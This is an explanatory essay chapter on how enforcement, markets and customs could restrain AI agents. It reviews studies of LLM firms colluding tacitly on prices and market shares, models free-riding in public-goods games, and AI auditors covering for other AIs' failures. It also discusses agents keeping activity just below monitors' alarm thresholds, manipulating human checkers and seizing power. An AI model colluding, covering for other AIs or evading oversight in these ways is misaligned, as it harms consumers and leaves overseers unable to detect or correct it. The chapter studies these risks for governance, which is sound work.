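*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested how much difference enforcement makes. Two AI models each ran a firm in a simulated market and decided each round how much of two products to make. The more of a product the firms made, the lower its price. The firms could not message each other, but they could see past prices and quantities. In an earlier version of this game, AI firms had divided the market without any agreement, each leaving one product almost entirely to the other.

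The study compared three arrangements. Some firms had no rules and tried to make as much profit as possible. Others had a written ban on collusion in their instructions, with no penalty for ignoring it. The rest played under public rules that a computer program enforced. The program used fixed tests to look for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product or both firms changing their output in step. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35, 75 and finally 100 per cent of a round's profits, and as a last resort suspended it for several rounds. A firm that behaved better for two rounds earned a credit towards reducing its fines. Every round, both firms received a notice of their standing and how to restore it.

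Three pairings used the same model for both firms, and three used models from different companies. Each arrangement had 90 runs, 15 per pairing. The researchers graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) by comparing the firms' output with what fully competing firms would have produced.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
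| **Runs with strong or severe collusion** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| **Average grade** | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Enforcement reduced the number of runs with severe collusion from 45 to 5 and lowered the average grade in all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect. Two firms run by Grok-4 Fast colluded less under the ban, but two run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more. Mixing models from different companies did not reliably prevent collusion.

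The deterrence condition helps to explain these results. Suppose a firm would make 100 a round by competing and 120 by dividing the market. Under a ban without penalties, it would still make the extra 20 by colluding. A fine of 35 per cent would take 42 of the 120, so collusion would stop paying once the chance of a fine in each round exceeded 20/42, or about 48 per cent. At the next level, a fine of 75 per cent would take 90, and the chance would only have to exceed about 22 per cent.

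The experiment made police work unusually easy. The firms could not hide their output, change their names or leave, and the program could always identify which one to fine. The program also relied on some of the same figures that the researchers used to measure collusion, so a firm that learned to keep those figures low would have escaped detection by both. The threat of punishment did not keep order by itself, since the program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. The results are good evidence that penalties influenced these models more than instructions did, but they offer little evidence about offenders that can hide.

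### When agents punish one another

In that experiment, the program lost nothing by punishing firms. Many proposals for a world of many AIs expect the AIs to police each other, and experiments that let them do so have been much less encouraging. Most use a *public-goods game*. Typically, four players receive 20 tokens each per round and choose how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so a contributor loses 0.6 tokens on each one while the group gains 0.6 overall. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens instead of 20.

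People usually start by contributing about half their tokens and give less as the game goes on. Researchers can add a stage in which a player may give up one token to make another player lose three. In experiments with people, adding this stage raised average contributions in the last round from about 3 tokens to 15.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran the same kind of game with six sizes of one open model, Qwen 2.5. Punishment lowered the final contribution at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. In three of the six sizes, players who contributed more also received more punishment. People sometimes punish generous players too, often in revenge, but the models did it from the first round, before there was anything to avenge. Teo warns that the models' choice of targets varied a good deal with size and wording. The software also counted unreadable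 answers as decisions not to punish.

Punishing the wrong players weakens the threat, because an AI that may suffer anyway has less reason to behave. What deters is the difference between an offender's chance of punishment and an innocent player's:

(offender's chance − innocent player's chance) × sanction > gain.

If an offence is worth 10 to an AI and police catch 20 per cent of offenders, the sanction has to exceed 50 to deter it. If police also punish 5 per cent of innocent AIs by mistake, the sanction has to exceed 67. If they punish 20 per cent of innocent AIs, no sanction is large enough. And if generous players are more likely to be punished than selfish ones, harsher punishment makes selfishness more attractive.

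A larger comparison, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), tested twelve open-weight models and had similar results. Allowing punishment lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared, in one case by about half of a player's tokens. Contributions tended to fall more in models that spent more on punishment, and did not change in the two that never punished anyone.

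This does not prove that punishment caused the damage, because a model that misunderstands the game might both punish too much and contribute too little. Five of the models were also contributing at least 89 per cent of their tokens by the last round without punishment, so punishment could hardly raise their contributions. Small changes in how a game is presented can also affect cooperation. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, swapping the order of two options reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

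Some models cooperate well with little punishment. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model each chose every round between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that allowed neither. People in a similar experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished. Copies of Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens out of 20, slightly more than people did, and punished about once for every 17 rewards. Models trained to reason at length generally did worse. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4 tokens and reasoned that it could earn more by keeping its tokens while others contributed.

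Preferring rewards makes sense in a group that already cooperates. In this game, a reward moved one token from one player to another, while each punishment destroyed four. But rewards are a weak basis for policing, because somebody has to keep supplying them, while a credible threat uses few resources if everybody obeys. A reward of 5 also will not stop an AI that can gain 10 by breaking the rule.

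The experiments differ too much to compare directly, and all of them used models well behind the best of late 2026. Still, they give some reason to prefer a separate enforcer with published rules to a population of AIs that punish as they see fit. The enforcing program in *Institutional AI* told firms what they had done wrong and how to recover, while a player who contributed 15 tokens and then lost six to an anonymous punisher received neither explanation.

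### Who checks the enforcers

If AIs commit offences faster than people can investigate them, some of the police will have to be AIs. Evans and colleagues worry that financial regulators will otherwise have little more than spreadsheets to oversee AI trading platforms. They suggest that governments use AIs with explicitly chosen values, such as fairness and due process, to check the AIs of private companies and of other branches of government. Those AIs would check the government's AIs in return. For example, a court's AI might evaluate whether a ministry's AI assessed risks in a way the constitution allows.

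They compare this with a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, lawyer and jury are clear, whoever fills them. Defining AI police by their role avoids some problems of identity, because a government can remove a failing auditor without deciding whether it is the same AI as last year's. But removing it achieves nothing if the replacement is another copy of the same model. An AI auditor might also hide another AI's failures to avoid harming it, as some models have done in tests.

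The deterrence condition also applies to enforcers, since they can break rules too. An offender facing a fine of 50 would pay an inspector nearly 50 to ignore the offence. If the chance of catching a corrupt inspector is 20 per cent, the inspector's penalty has to exceed 250. The inspector would then pay up to 250 to silence whoever caught it, so the next penalty has to exceed 1,250, and so on. If each inspector caught 90 per cent of corruption in the one below, the penalties would rise only from 50 to 56 and then 62. Adding layers of inspectors is therefore much less useful than making corruption easy to detect.

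Public evidence is one way to do that. In the market experiment, the enforcing program could impose only the penalties in its published rules, and it recorded every decision in a log that outsiders could check. One part of the program requested penalties and another checked whether the rules allowed them. The checker rejected 244 requests to suspend a firm because the evidence of collusion had not continued long enough. Ruan wants a similar separation on a larger scale, with different bodies writing the rules, carrying out the work and judging the results.

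Kolt's warning about a legal monoculture also applies to such a separation. Governments seldom train leading models, so a public auditor may well run on a model from a company it inspects. The government could inspect each company with a competitor's model. The competitor would have no reason to hide the company's faults but might have one to exaggerate them, so a person or a third model would need to check the evidence.

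AI police also have to be strong enough to stop the most powerful offender without becoming a danger themselves. If the largest AI power holds 40 per cent of the world's computing power, a police force with 45 per cent could stop it, but that force would itself be the most likely to rule the world. A force with 5 per cent would be much safer, but it would need help from the AIs that held the other 55 per cent, and they would help only if they still saw an advantage in backing the law.

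## Markets: what competition and prices restrain

Customers can penalise an AI without help from the police, by not buying from it. A company whose AI deletes a client's files will probably lose the client. Rivals can also win customers from any seller that charges too much. If an AI has to pay for chips and electricity, their prices limit how much of them it can use.

Prices restrain an AI without anyone judging its plans. Suppose an AI wants to run 10,000 more copies of itself on machines that rent for $2 an hour each. The copies have to bring in $20,000 an hour to cover the rent. If hospitals start bidding for the same machines and the rent doubles, the AI has to find another $20,000 an hour or give up some of the machines. But a rich AI can keep paying the rent, whatever it uses the machines for.

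When customers leave, the company that runs the AI bears most of the loss. Competition can still restrain an AI that doesn't care about money, because a company that is losing business has a reason to retrain or replace its model. The company will look for a model that customers like better, but that model may only be better at hiding its mistakes.

### Harms that no price covers

Buyers and sellers have little reason to avoid harming third parties. Suppose a job costs $1.20 with a careful AI and $1.00 with a careless one, but once in every thousand jobs the careless AI causes $500 of damage to a stranger. That damage averages 50 cents a job, which brings the full cost of using the careless AI to $1.50. Customers save 20 cents by choosing it, so competition pushes careful companies to become careless. A tax of 50 cents on each careless job would make the careful AI the cheaper choice, but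 a government has to impose it.

Prices and competition do not restrain theft. An AI that steals computing time pays no rent, however high the rent goes, and its victims are not customers who could switch to a competitor.

An AI that seizes power no longer needs customers. Until then, the market may help it, since excellent service earns it money for chips and access to its customers' computers. Good behaviour towards customers is therefore weak evidence of what an AI would do if it no longer depended on them.

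### Customers who do not notice

Even in ordinary trade, customers leave a bad seller only if they can tell that it is bad. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and bargained without asking them to approve anything. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

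The company ran four versions of the market at once, only one of which counted. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. The employees did not know about this difference.

Opus agents got better terms than Haiku agents. For the same item, they received $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference, so an owner could not make up for a weak agent by telling it to be tough.

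The employees barely noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

The result casts doubt on the idea that customers will drive out weak or disloyal agents. An agent that quietly favoured the other side by $2 a deal would have been about as hard to notice as Haiku. However, this was a small, friendly market among colleagues spending the company's money, and people may check prices more carefully when buying a house.

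Agents that misjudge what their owners want can also distort prices for everyone. Suppose a million shopping agents choose between tea and coffee. If some overrate their owner's liking for tea and others underrate it, the mistakes roughly cancel out. If all run on the same model and it overrates tea, the price of tea rises, farmers plant more of it, and people end up with tea they don't want. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) concludes that prices remain reliable if each buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

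The economists Ely and Szentes model a more extreme failure. In their model, AIs can make either goods for people or more AIs. Some are mutants that multiply faster than the rest, and nobody can reliably tell them apart from AIs that work properly. The mutants take over until AIs produce only more AIs, and people have nothing left to consume. The result depends on the mutants staying hidden, but it shows that a market can keep running without serving any human customer.

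### High prices without an agreement

Competition between sellers can fail even if customers know exactly what they are buying. Suppose two shops sell the same headphones, which they buy for $10 a pair. Every day 100 customers buy from whichever shop is cheaper, and they split evenly if the prices are equal. At $20, each shop makes $500 a day. A shop that cuts its price to $19 gets all the customers and makes $900. If the shops thought only about today, they would keep undercutting each other until the price fell to about $11, where each makes $50.

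Now suppose both shops let software set their prices by a simple rule. The software charges $20 as long as the other shop does. If the other shop cuts its price, the software charges $11 for three days and then goes back to $20. The table compares the profits of a shop that cuts its price once with those of a shop that does not.

| Day | Both stay at $20 | One cuts to $19 on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
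| **1** | $500 | $900 |
| **2** | $500 | $50 |
| **3** | $500 | $50 |
| **4** | $500 | $50 |
| **Total** | $2,000 | $1,050 |

The price cut would gain a shop $400 on the first day and lose it $1,350 over the next three, so neither shop has a reason to make it. Customers keep paying $20, even though the shops have never exchanged a message. The same mechanism sustains cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here the customers bear the cost.

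Fast software makes it easier for shops to keep prices high. If the second shop checked its rival's prices only once a week, the first would gain $2,800 before the price war began, so cutting its price would be profitable. Software that checks every minute removes almost all of that gain. High prices are harder to sustain when there are more sellers. With ten shops, a shop that undercut the rest would gain $800 on the first day and lose only $90 on each day of the price war, so the war would have to last nine days to deter it.

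Learning programs can discover such strategies by themselves. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple programs set prices for two firms in a simulated market. Each program could charge any of 15 prices and remembered only the two firms' prices from the previous round. For every possible pair of those prices, it kept a score for each price it might charge next, and it updated the score according to the profits that followed. It tried prices at random at first, then gradually shifted to those with the highest scores. Profits ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

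The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and in most cases prices took five to seven rounds to recover. The initial cut was unprofitable more than 95 per cent of the time and lowered the first program's long-run profits by 3 to 4 per cent on average.

Two tests by Calvano and colleagues suggest that the threat of retaliation helped keep their programs' prices high. Programs without a memory cannot retaliate, and very short-sighted ones have little reason to fear retaliation. Both kinds earned profits much closer to the competitive level. For the programs tested, these results count against some economists' suspicion that such programs have just failed to learn and that more experimenting would bring prices down.

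With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down, which would take more than a year and a half at one price a minute. Language models do not need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents did not know how demand worked or that their competitor was an AI, and they could not communicate. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and the researchers later found the same with GPT-5.2.

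Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. One version repeated the importance of profit, while the other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

To find out why, the researchers reset the market to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's price by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. Substituting a plan to undercut the competitor lowered the price by about as much. Plans to avoid retaliation therefore explain part of the agents' behaviour, but these effects are too small to explain all of it. Models can also avoid competing by dividing products between them, as in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the study on which *Institutional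 AI* based its market game.

Mixing models from different companies did not reliably prevent collusion in that game, and a test with more firms had a similar result. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested four-firm markets with various combinations of cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Four copies of Claude got 79 per cent of the way to monopoly profits, and four of Gemini 72 per cent. Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than unmixed ones. A market with one model from each company was less collusive than the average unmixed market, but adding Gemini to a market tended to increase collusion, because Gemini started with high prices.

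Competition restrains prices better when there are more firms. In the experiments by Calvano and colleagues, the profit gain from collusion fell from 85 per cent of the possible maximum with two firms to 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. But AI may also reduce the number of firms. Hadfield and Koh point out that human firms stop growing partly because information travels badly through them and employees shirk. AI agents might have neither problem. In one model they describe, falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few firms, each operating in many industries.

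There is also some evidence from real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

These results matter for more than petrol prices, because Drexler recommends narrow communication channels as a defence against collusion. The agents colluded even though their only channel was the list of past prices, and sellers have to publish prices to do business. However, the agents repeated the same task hundreds of times and could always see whether the others had kept to the high price, conditions that a plot to take power would seldom offer.

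### Whether competition law can reach it

Competition authorities typically act against explicit agreements between competitors, and the two shops never made one. A court would find nothing incriminating in any message the shops had sent, or in the instructions that Fish and colleagues gave their agents. The owners might not know what was happening. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

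Some cases would be easier to prosecute. If AIs discuss prices with each other, their messages can serve as evidence, as in an ordinary cartel case. If competitors buy the same pricing software, investigators can at least ask what its supplier promised them. Hadfield and Koh suspect a supplier might profit by selling agents that are good at keeping prices high.

For the rest, legislators could prohibit the retaliation itself. Investigators would find it easier to prove with software than with people, because they could run a pricing program in a simulated market, force its rival to cut prices and watch how the program responded. But competition should make a shop match a rival's lower price. It is the return to $20 afterwards that is suspicious, and the law would have to distinguish this from the end of an ordinary sale.

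Penalising high prices, whatever their cause, would avoid that problem but create others. In *Institutional AI*, fines for suspicious patterns of output reduced collusion, but a real authority would first have to work out what would have happened under competition. In Lee's experiment, four copies of OpenAI's model drifted to prices so high that they lost customers and made no extra profit. A price limit would have caught them too, although their problem was bad pricing.

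Blame is also hard to assign. Gemini usually raised prices in the mixed markets, but DeepSeek's model, which charged slightly less, made the most money. Fining the firm that first raised its price would therefore not penalize the one that gained most.

Fish and colleagues report that Daniel Glad, an official at the US Justice Department, told a conference in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". This puts pressure on companies to understand their pricing software. But a company may understand its software perfectly and still have made no agreement with anyone, so a law that prohibits only agreements would not apply to the two shops.

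### When many programs react alike

In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in value in roughly 15 minutes. Automated traders reacted to falling prices much faster than people could step in. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) say trading algorithms set off the crash, while Hadfield and Koh say only that the algorithms probably made it worse. The more cautious account fits a study that both papers cite. The study found that automated market makers, which stand ready to buy and sell, could bear less risk than traditional ones and so could not absorb the wave of selling.

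Similar reactions can turn a small fall into a crash. Suppose 100 automated traders hold the same share, and each sale lowers the price by 0.2 per cent of its starting value. One trader sells once the price has fallen by 1 per cent, the next at 2 per cent, and so on. If bad news lowers the price by 2 per cent, two traders sell, the total fall reaches 2.4 per cent, and the selling stops. If all 100 traders instead sell at 2 per cent, the same news lowers the price by 22 per cent.

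The fall is so much larger in the second case because all 100 traders react at the same point, not because any of them sells sooner than the two who sold in the first. Copies of one model would be more similar to each other than most human traders are. Speed adds to the danger, because a fall that took a week would give other investors time to notice that the share was cheap.

Stock exchanges use *circuit breakers*, which halt trading after a sharp fall. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose a graduated version for AI agents. A sudden rise in activity would first make transactions more expensive or slow the busiest agents, and would stop all non-essential business only as a last resort. They also suggest a tiny tax on every interaction. If the tax were a tenth of a cent, an agent that made ten offers before buying a sofa would pay one cent, and one that made a million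 would pay $1,000.

### Markets built for AI agents

These safeguards are part of a larger proposal for people to design separate markets for AI agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* calls such a market a *sandbox economy* and describes it by its *permeability*, meaning how easily events in either it or the human economy affect the other.

Suppose two AI assistants are trying to book the same hotel room for their owners. One gives way, and the other pays it in a currency that only AI agents use. The assistant that gave way can later spend this money on something its owner wants more. Because people don't use this currency, their wages and savings keep their value if it collapses.

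The sandbox never gives complete protection, because the hotel and its guests are outside it. Agents must be able to exchange their currency for dollars at some point, and a crash can spread through that exchange. The more business moves into the sandbox, the more a crash there will hurt everyone outside. A single company cannot solve this, since it may lose customers if it keeps its agents in a slow, isolated market while its competitors do not. The researchers expect that, without a deliberate effort to prevent it, a vast agent economy will emerge with few barriers between it and the human economy.

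*Distributional AGI Safety*, which also predicts that general AI may emerge from a network of agents, proposes four layers of protection for such a market. The first is the rules of the market. The second is a set of minimum standards for each agent, which must resist manipulation and, when an authorised person tells it to, stop both its own work and any work it has passed on to others. In the third, people and AI systems monitor the market for dangerous patterns, such as a group of agents rapidly acquiring computing power. The fourth lies outside the market and includes liability law, compulsory insurance and international agreements.

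The case for several layers depends on them failing for different reasons. If each of four layers independently misses a fifth of dangers, only about one danger in 600 gets past them all. But layers that all rely on the same model may miss the same fifth.

The market's own rules are the most detailed part of the proposal, and each makes the market less useful in some way.

| Rule | How it should work | What it costs |
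|---|---|---|
| **Insulation** | Agents reach outside data and systems only through monitored channels | Checks delay the work |
| **Separate roles** | An agent registered as a data analyst cannot run programs | Jobs that need both skills take longer |
| **Reputation** | Marketplaces sign records of past deals, which later customers can check | Honest newcomers struggle to find work |
| **Fees for harm** | An agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates pays more | Somebody has to estimate the harm in advance |
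| **Circuit breakers** | Business slows or stops when activity becomes abnormal | Harmless and urgent business stops too |

Insulating a market can take a lot of labour if people must approve what agents do. If agents propose a million important actions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, the market needs more than 4,000 people working eight hours a day. Checking one action in a hundred would take about 42 people, but a harmful action would have a 99 per cent chance of going through unchecked. Tomašev and colleagues also worry that a very capable AI might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the people checking its actions.

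Reputation works only if agents cannot fake it. A dishonest company could register a thousand agents that praise one another, so a buyer has to know which marketplace signed a record and trust that marketplace. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests also requiring, for some purposes, proof that an account belongs to a unique human, for example through an iris scan. Some people would reasonably object to providing such proof in order to use a shopping agent.

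Safety checks can also put agents at a disadvantage, like the careful AI that charged $1.20. The researchers hope certified agents will be able to charge more. Customers might pay extra to keep an agent from losing their own money, but they have less reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Fees or liability would have to cover the difference, but the researchers accept that it isn't always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task beforehand.

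They also want to keep some of the limits secret, because an agent that knows the exact threshold for an alarm can stay just below it. But secret limits make it harder for honest agents to comply and for outsiders to check the enforcers. Publishing the rules but not the exact thresholds might be a reasonable compromise, as tax authorities publish the law but not how they choose whom to audit.

*Virtual Agent Economies* also proposes using markets to make outcomes fairer. Following the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, it would give every user's agent the same budget to bid for shared resources such as computing time. Ideally, no user would then prefer what another user's agent had bought. The paper acknowledges that a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly. *Project Deal* gives some support to this concern, because every agent started with $100 and those running on Opus still did better.

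Such a market needs an operator with the power to freeze accounts and exclude agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the AIs themselves, might take over these controls. An AI that could exclude its rivals from every important market would be partway to becoming a singleton. Dividing the controls among several operators would reduce that danger but slow the response to a crash.

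### Institutions that agent markets lack

These designs assume that buyers, courts and regulators can tell agents apart. Hadfield and Koh point out that people had to invent ways to identify one another. In the fourth century BCE, Qin rulers in China imposed surnames on the population, partly to collect taxes. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land and use the courts to enforce contracts. Companies today have to register before they can sue. AI agents have no equivalent identity, so a trader may not know who, if anyone, will be held responsible if an agent breaks an agreement.

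One solution is to register every agent to a person or company that is responsible for whatever it does. This conflicts with the usual limits on liability, because courts seldom hold people responsible for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. Suppose an owner tells an agent to make $1 million, and it does so by selling fake medicine. The owner might honestly say that nobody could have predicted this from the instruction. If courts accept that defence, the victims may get nothing, but if they always reject it, careful people may be afraid to use agents at all. Hadfield and Koh discuss the alternative of letting agents own assets that a court can seize.

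Some work may be too dangerous to leave to any agent that can find a customer. Governments license doctors and lawyers, and Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may need something similar before they can work in fields such as law, finance or critical infrastructure. Regulators can test a finished car without knowing much about the factory, but testing an advanced model properly before licensing it may require information about its training, which developers keep secret. Governments and universities cannot easily build a comparable model to study, because training one is too expensive.

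Traders also need records of how agents have behaved, and somebody has to decide how long to keep them. A permanent record gives an agent a reason to keep its promises, but one accidental breach could exclude it from the market forever. Customers may also favour a few agents with long, good records, even if newer ones are better. Deleting old records would help newcomers compete, but it would also help agents that deserved their bad reputations.

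Some agents might falsify their records. In one model that Hadfield and Koh cite, cooperation always breaks down if long-lived agents can do this, though agents with somewhat shorter careers can sometimes keep cooperating.

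## Customs: rules that AI populations form and pass on

A bad record harms a seller only if buyers act on it, and often no law or marketplace requires them to. They may do so out of *custom*, a rule that no authority enacted but that members of a group follow because others expect them to or penalise those who don't. AI agents that deal with one another regularly may well develop their own customs. These could restrain AIs in matters too small or too fast for courts and police, but they could also make misconduct normal.

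### Custom, law, habit and training

One way to tell a custom from other rules is that it lasts only while enough others keep it. A law lasts until a legislature repeals it, and until then the police can enforce it even if most people ignore it. A habit does not depend on anyone else, so someone who drinks coffee at eight every morning would carry on if all the neighbours switched to tea. A rule that a developer trains into a model is also supposed to hold whatever other AIs do.

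*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar test for the simplest customs, which it calls conventions. The test would be to change someone's memories so that everyone they ever met said "duck duck duck" instead of "hello". If they then began to say it too, the greeting was a convention, which people repeat mainly because others did so before. Nobody can do this to a person, but researchers can easily edit the text in which an AI agent stores its memories.

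A convention alone cannot stop anyone from doing what they would rather do. Leibo and colleagues think a group needs a widespread pattern of approval and disapproval to do that. Customs can therefore work by convention alone when nobody would gain by breaking them, but they need approval and disapproval behind them when someone would.

### Following a rule because others do

A custom can hold without any threat of punishment, as when people drive on the right because everyone else does. Suppose AI agents arranging deliveries can write times in either of two formats. Two agents that use the same format gain 1 each, and two that use different formats gain nothing because the delivery goes wrong. If a fraction x of the others use the first format, using it is worth x on average and using the second is worth 1 − x, so each agent does best to use the format that most others use.

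Such a custom can survive even if it is a poor one. Suppose the second format prevents mistakes, so that a deal between two agents that use it is worth 3 to each. Using it is then worth 3(1 − x), and the first format still pays better if

x > 3(1 − x), or x > 3/4.

Agents that began with the first format will keep it until more than a quarter of them have switched to the second, although the second would be better for all of them.

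In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether AI agents form conventions without being told to. In their *naming game*, a program repeatedly picked two of 24 agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five encounters, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group. The researchers prompted the model to predict what a player would choose and counted the prediction as that player's move.

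The researchers ran separate groups on each of four models, three from Meta's Llama family and one Claude model. Every model's groups agreed on a single letter, usually quickly. Groups of 200 agents and groups with 26 letters to choose from also reached agreement. Once a group had settled on a letter, it kept it.

### A preference that no single agent had

Any letter would have worked equally well, but the groups settled on some far more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, because most agents picked A at the start. When they could choose only Q or M, agents with no memories showed no clear preference, but groups still tended to settle on M.

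For one Llama model, the researchers traced this preference to the first few encounters. After a match, an agent nearly always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched. The preference for M appeared in agents that had failed to match twice. Those that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. This gave M a small advantage, which grew as agents met M more often and had more success with it.

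A developer who tested these agents one at a time would find nothing wrong. Their shared preference is harmless when the choice is between two letters, but agents might develop a similar one among suppliers or job applicants. In *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), Baronchelli makes a related point about the going prices and standard terms that agents reach by dealing with one another. The agents have people's authority to make their own individual bargains, but "the terms they settle into have no author".

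The researchers also tried to overturn conventions. After a group had settled on one letter, they added a *committed minority*, agents that always played the other letter. In earlier experiments with people, about 25 per cent of the group was enough to change everyone's choice. Among the AIs, the share needed ranged from 2 per cent, or a single agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. One model's groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

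A few agents could therefore establish a good custom or destroy one, and it is hard to predict how many would be needed. Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers might use this to steer a population. But all the agents in a group ran on the same model, which was much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and none could gain by breaking the convention. The experiment shows that AIs can form customs that benefit everyone who follows them, but it did not test whether they would keep a promise when they could gain by breaking it.

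### Remembering who cheated

A custom that requires some sacrifice can survive if anyone who breaks it loses later business. This is easy to arrange between two traders who meet every week, but much harder among strangers. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) uses a model of medieval merchants to show how strangers could trust one another without police.

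Suppose an honest deal is worth 1 to each merchant. A merchant who cheats an honest partner gets 3, and the partner loses 2. If both cheat, both get 0. In a small community, the next merchant to meet a cheat could punish him by cheating him back, and anyone who didn't would become a target too. With these payoffs, honesty is worthwhile if δ, again the weight on the next round, is at least 2/3, even if no two merchants ever meet twice. But this works only if merchants know how others have behaved. In a large community where nobody knows anyone's past, all merchants cheat at every opportunity.

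A judge who keeps records can solve the problem:

1. Before a deal, each merchant pays the judge a fee to find out whether the other owes unpaid damages.
2. They do business only if both have asked and neither owes anything.
3. A merchant whose partner cheats can complain to the judge, at some expense.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages, but cannot force the cheat to do so.
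5. If the cheat does not pay, the judge records the debt, and other merchants refuse to deal with the cheat.

Let Q be the fee, C the expense of complaining, J the damages and α what a cheat gets. If paying damages costs the cheat exactly what the victim receives, the arrangement works when

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ J ≥ the larger of α − 1 and C.

The left side is the value of all later honest trade. If damages exceed it, a cheat would rather leave the market than pay. Damages must also be at least as large as the gain from cheating, and large enough to make complaining worthwhile. With a fee of 0.2, a complaint expense of 0.5 and δ = 0.8, later trade is worth 3.2, so any damages between 2 and 3.2 meet all three conditions. At δ = 0.7, later trade is worth only about 1.9, so no level of damages meets them.

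If δ is high enough, the arrangement can survive strong temptation and high costs. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating brings in seven times as much as an honest deal, the fee takes a third of the profit, and only half of any damages reaches the victim. Honesty is still more profitable at δ = 0.9. The judge needs only a list of unpaid damages, not everyone's full history. Merchants also have a selfish reason to consult the list, because those who haven't paid the fee can't bring a complaint to the judge.

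The judge may also be dishonest and threaten to falsely list an honest merchant unless the merchant pays a bribe. In the model, merchants expect a judge who has taken one bribe from them to keep asking for more. A merchant who pays therefore expects no profit from later trade, and the best plan is to cheat once and leave, which is worth at most 2.8 with the payoffs above. A merchant who refuses loses one deal but keeps later trade worth 3.2. Milgrom and colleagues thought it would be harder to stop judges from taking bribes to hide merchants' real debts.

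The model was partly inspired by the Champagne fairs, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. But Edwards and Ogilvie's *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (2011) found that public courts enforced contracts there. By the 1260s, the fairs' officials could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. The fairs are therefore poor evidence that large-scale trade can do without police, although the model's logic still holds. Exclusion did play a part, but a ruler used it. After people from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–43, the count of Champagne threatened to ban all merchants from Piacenza unless the victims received compensation.

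### Why a lasting name matters

The judge's list is useless if a cheat can return under another name. In the example, cheating brings in 2 more than an honest deal, so an AI that can get a new name for less than 2 will cheat, change its name and keep trading. Charging newcomers more than 2 would prevent this, but an honest newcomer earning 0.8 a deal would need at least three deals to earn it back.

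A judge may also struggle to decide which AI to list. *How to Count AIs* points out that what looks like one agent is often several instances of different models. If the judge lists only one copy of a model, the others can keep trading. Listing every copy would punish thousands of owners who did nothing wrong.

An AI may also expect few future deals. If there is an even chance that its owner will replace it after each deal, it can expect only one more on average, worth 0.8. It would rather cheat than protect that 0.8, unless it cares about the later profits of its owner or successor.

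AIs have one advantage over medieval merchants because they can consult a shared list almost instantly and for almost nothing. But in the example, removing the fee entirely lowers the required δ only from about 0.71 to 0.67, which helps much less than making a name expensive to replace.

### How cheating spread among agents

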